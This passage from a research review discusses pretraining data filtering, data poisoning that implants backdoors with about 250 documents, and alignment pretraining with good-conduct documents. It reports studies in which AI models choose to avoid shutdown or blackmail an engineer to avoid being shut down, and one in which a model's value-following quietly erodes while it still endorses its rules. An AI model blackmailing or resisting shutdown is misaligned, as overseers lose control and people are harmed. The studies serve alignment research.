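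The number of dangerous documents that a filter misses may also matter more than their share of the data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), researchers planted malicious documents in the training data of models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. About 250 documents were enough to implant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a trigger sets off, in models of every size, although the largest trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A backdoor is much simpler than knowledge of a science, so 250 missed documents on a dangerous subject would not necessarily teach a model to use that knowledge.

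Rathi and Radford tested how classifier errors affect filtering by flipping some of the classifier's labels at random, in models with up to 521 million parameters. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, though further errors did less damage. They could compensate by also removing many tokens that the classifier considered only slightly likely to be medical. This removed nearly all the medical text, and larger models could still learn other subjects from what was left. However, stricter filtering made the models somewhat worse at everything.

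Random errors are probably easier to tolerate than the errors real filters make. If a filter misses one medical token in 20 at random, every medical subject becomes rare. A real filter might miss most of the text on one subject because it uses unusual terms or is in another language, and a model could then learn that subject almost as well as it would without filtering. Rathi and Radford warn that very capable models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get through, so that filtering becomes less effective again beyond some model size. They recommend testing models with more than 7 billion parameters.

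Shilov and colleagues tried to reduce the harm from text that filters miss. Their method reserves a small part of the network for the unwanted subject. Text labelled as being on that subject updates only the reserved parameters, which the developer sets to zero after training. Unlabelled text on the subject also tends to update these parameters, because they already respond to it. In models trained on English and Spanish stories, filtering quickly became less effective when some of the Spanish text was unlabelled, while the new method was less affected. Less Spanish leaked into the rest of the network as the models grew, but the largest had only 64 million parameters. On Wikipedia, the method slowed the learning of other subjects by 6%.

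### What filtering cannot keep out

A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when they could read the relevant summary. A safeguard added after training could block this, but no combination of defences worked when the researchers both retrained the model and supplied the text. A person who has already found the right paper gains less from the model's help, but a model with a search tool could find and combine papers on its own.

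Filtering is also hard to apply to skills with both good and bad uses. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists offensive hacking and defensive cybersecurity as an unresolved case. A developer could remove tutorials on building exploits, but a model needs to understand how programs fail in order to repair them. If Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability came from general improvements, as Anthropic believes, a filter that prevented it would have to remove much of the data that makes a model a good programmer. The paper also lists as open problems whether dangerous abilities can arise from harmless data and how this changes with scale.

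Medical knowledge is easier to filter out than most dangerous abilities because it is a large subject with its own vocabulary. Rathi and Radford also had labels from models far more capable than the ones they trained, whereas the developer of a frontier model has no stronger model to label its data. The medical and biological experiments both dealt mainly with factual knowledge. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours.

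O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because precise knowledge, such as a laboratory method, comes from few documents, so a filter can remove most of its sources. A tendency such as rudeness or obeying harmful requests does not depend on any particular fact, and a model can learn it from many kinds of text. Earlier studies found that filtering out toxic text sometimes made models easier to manipulate after safety training, perhaps because the models had not learned to recognise such text.

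### Adding examples of good conduct

If a filter can't remove a bad tendency, a developer can try to outweigh it with good examples. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether stories and articles about AI affect how a model behaves when it acts as an AI assistant. They wrote 4,174 questions that each gave the model a choice between a safe action and a harmful one, such as accepting a shutdown or avoiding it. For 2,671 of these, they had language models write thousands of news reports, research papers, science fiction stories and other documents about AI systems facing similar choices. The other 1,503 questions came from textbooks on AI safety and had no matching documents.

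The experiment used models with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 550 billion tokens of ordinary text. For some models, the training data also included about 1% extra text describing good or bad behaviour. For another, most discussion of AI was removed from the data. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action before any safety training.

| Training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without |
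|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad examples added | 51% | 40% |
| Good examples added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones, and it worked equally well on questions with no matching documents. After the same further training, and when instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model with good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Adding the examples only in the last 1% of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. The models with good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower on average across seven tests of general ability.

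The textbook questions were new to the models but similar to the others, since the same language model wrote both sets and every question offered two written options. Choosing the safe option on such a test is also much easier than acting safely during a long task.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reported a harder test. Researchers trained a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini on 340 million tokens of the same synthetic documents, then trained it to reason about maths and code. On Tice and colleagues' questions, good examples still helped, though by less. In conversations and in tasks that required tools, their advantage over bad examples disappeared. In conversation, models trained on either kind of document behaved at least as well as a model trained on neither, possibly because both kinds made the models more familiar with AI safety as a subject.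 The researchers left out safety training to isolate the effect of the documents, so the result doesn't show how the documents and safety training would work together.

Anthropic had more success with documents that explain why an action is right. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied a fictional scenario in which an AI agent can blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on documents about Anthropic's written principles for its Claude models, together with stories about well-behaved AI, lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. None of the stories targeted this kind of scenario. The improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, but that training was aimed at harmlessness, whereas OpenAI's was aimed at maths and code.

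The same researchers compared several kinds of conversation for fine-tuning. With 30 million tokens of scenarios similar to the test, in which the model behaved well, the average rate of harmful actions fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also explained the ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%, and with 85 million tokens of such data it fell to about 1%. The researchers got the same result with just 3 million tokens of conversations in which a person faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave advice. The model trained on this advice also did better on a broader safety test than the models trained on scenarios similar to the original test.

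### Situations nobody has foreseen

Developers cannot increase the frequency of a situation that nobody has thought of, but they can give the model more examples of the principles that should apply there, in as many different settings as possible. Kutasov and colleagues rely on this because, as they acknowledge, nobody can list every situation in which a model might do harm. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that training a model on descriptions of how it should behave can affect what it learns from later examples. Two models fine-tuned on identical conversations ended up with different values because they had previously been trained on different descriptions.

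This approach assumes that the model will treat a new situation as another case of something it has learned. Some models did this on the comparison task planted in OLMo's training data. But ethical principles are less precise than that task, and several principles can fit the same examples.

Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, studied this problem in a fictional world where a model assigned crews to trading voyages, either by following a charter of rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 examples in which the charter and the lowest price led to the same choice. When the two later conflicted, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. This fell to 13% when 164 of the fine-tuning examples (2%)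 showed the cheapest crew being chosen over the charter's choice. The model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation, so a developer who only asked about its values would not have noticed the change.

Another experiment tested whether models followed rules that they had read about but never practised. The charter had seven clauses, and the fine-tuning examples covered only five. The table shows how often the models followed the other two.

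| Model | Without charter documents | With charter documents |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% |
| GLM-4.5-Air, about 110B | 19% | 53% |

The gain was about three times as large in the larger model. Charter documents had not affected a 4B model at any dose the researchers tried. This is the most direct evidence here that size helps a model apply principles to cases its fine-tuning did not cover. However, the models come from different families, and most results come from a single run. Even the largest model broke the unpractised rules nearly half the time.

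The documents also contained examples of AI systems following the two rules, which made the rules more familiar than an unforeseen situation would be. When the researchers replaced those examples with general descriptions, the benefit shrank in both models, and general descriptions are all a developer could supply for a situation nobody has foreseen.

Baines and colleagues found that larger models also had no advantage in a second setting, an invented programming language called Python 4. Models with 12 billion to about 110 billion parameters read documents about the language's rules, then practised half of those rules during fine-tuning. As fine-tuning continued, models of every size followed the unpractised rules less often. Sobotka and colleagues' experiments with invented facts also suggest that larger models can memorise more while generalising less.

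Training models to act well in realistic situations may carry over to new situations better than having them read about such situations. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) rewarded good behaviour in areas such as health and education, and report improvements beyond the areas they trained on. Kutasov and colleagues found that models improved faster on their safety tests when training included more varied instructions and tool descriptions, even though the tools were never useful for the task. But they have no systematic evidence on how their methods work in larger models, and Tice and colleagues leave open how much good-conduct data a larger model would need.
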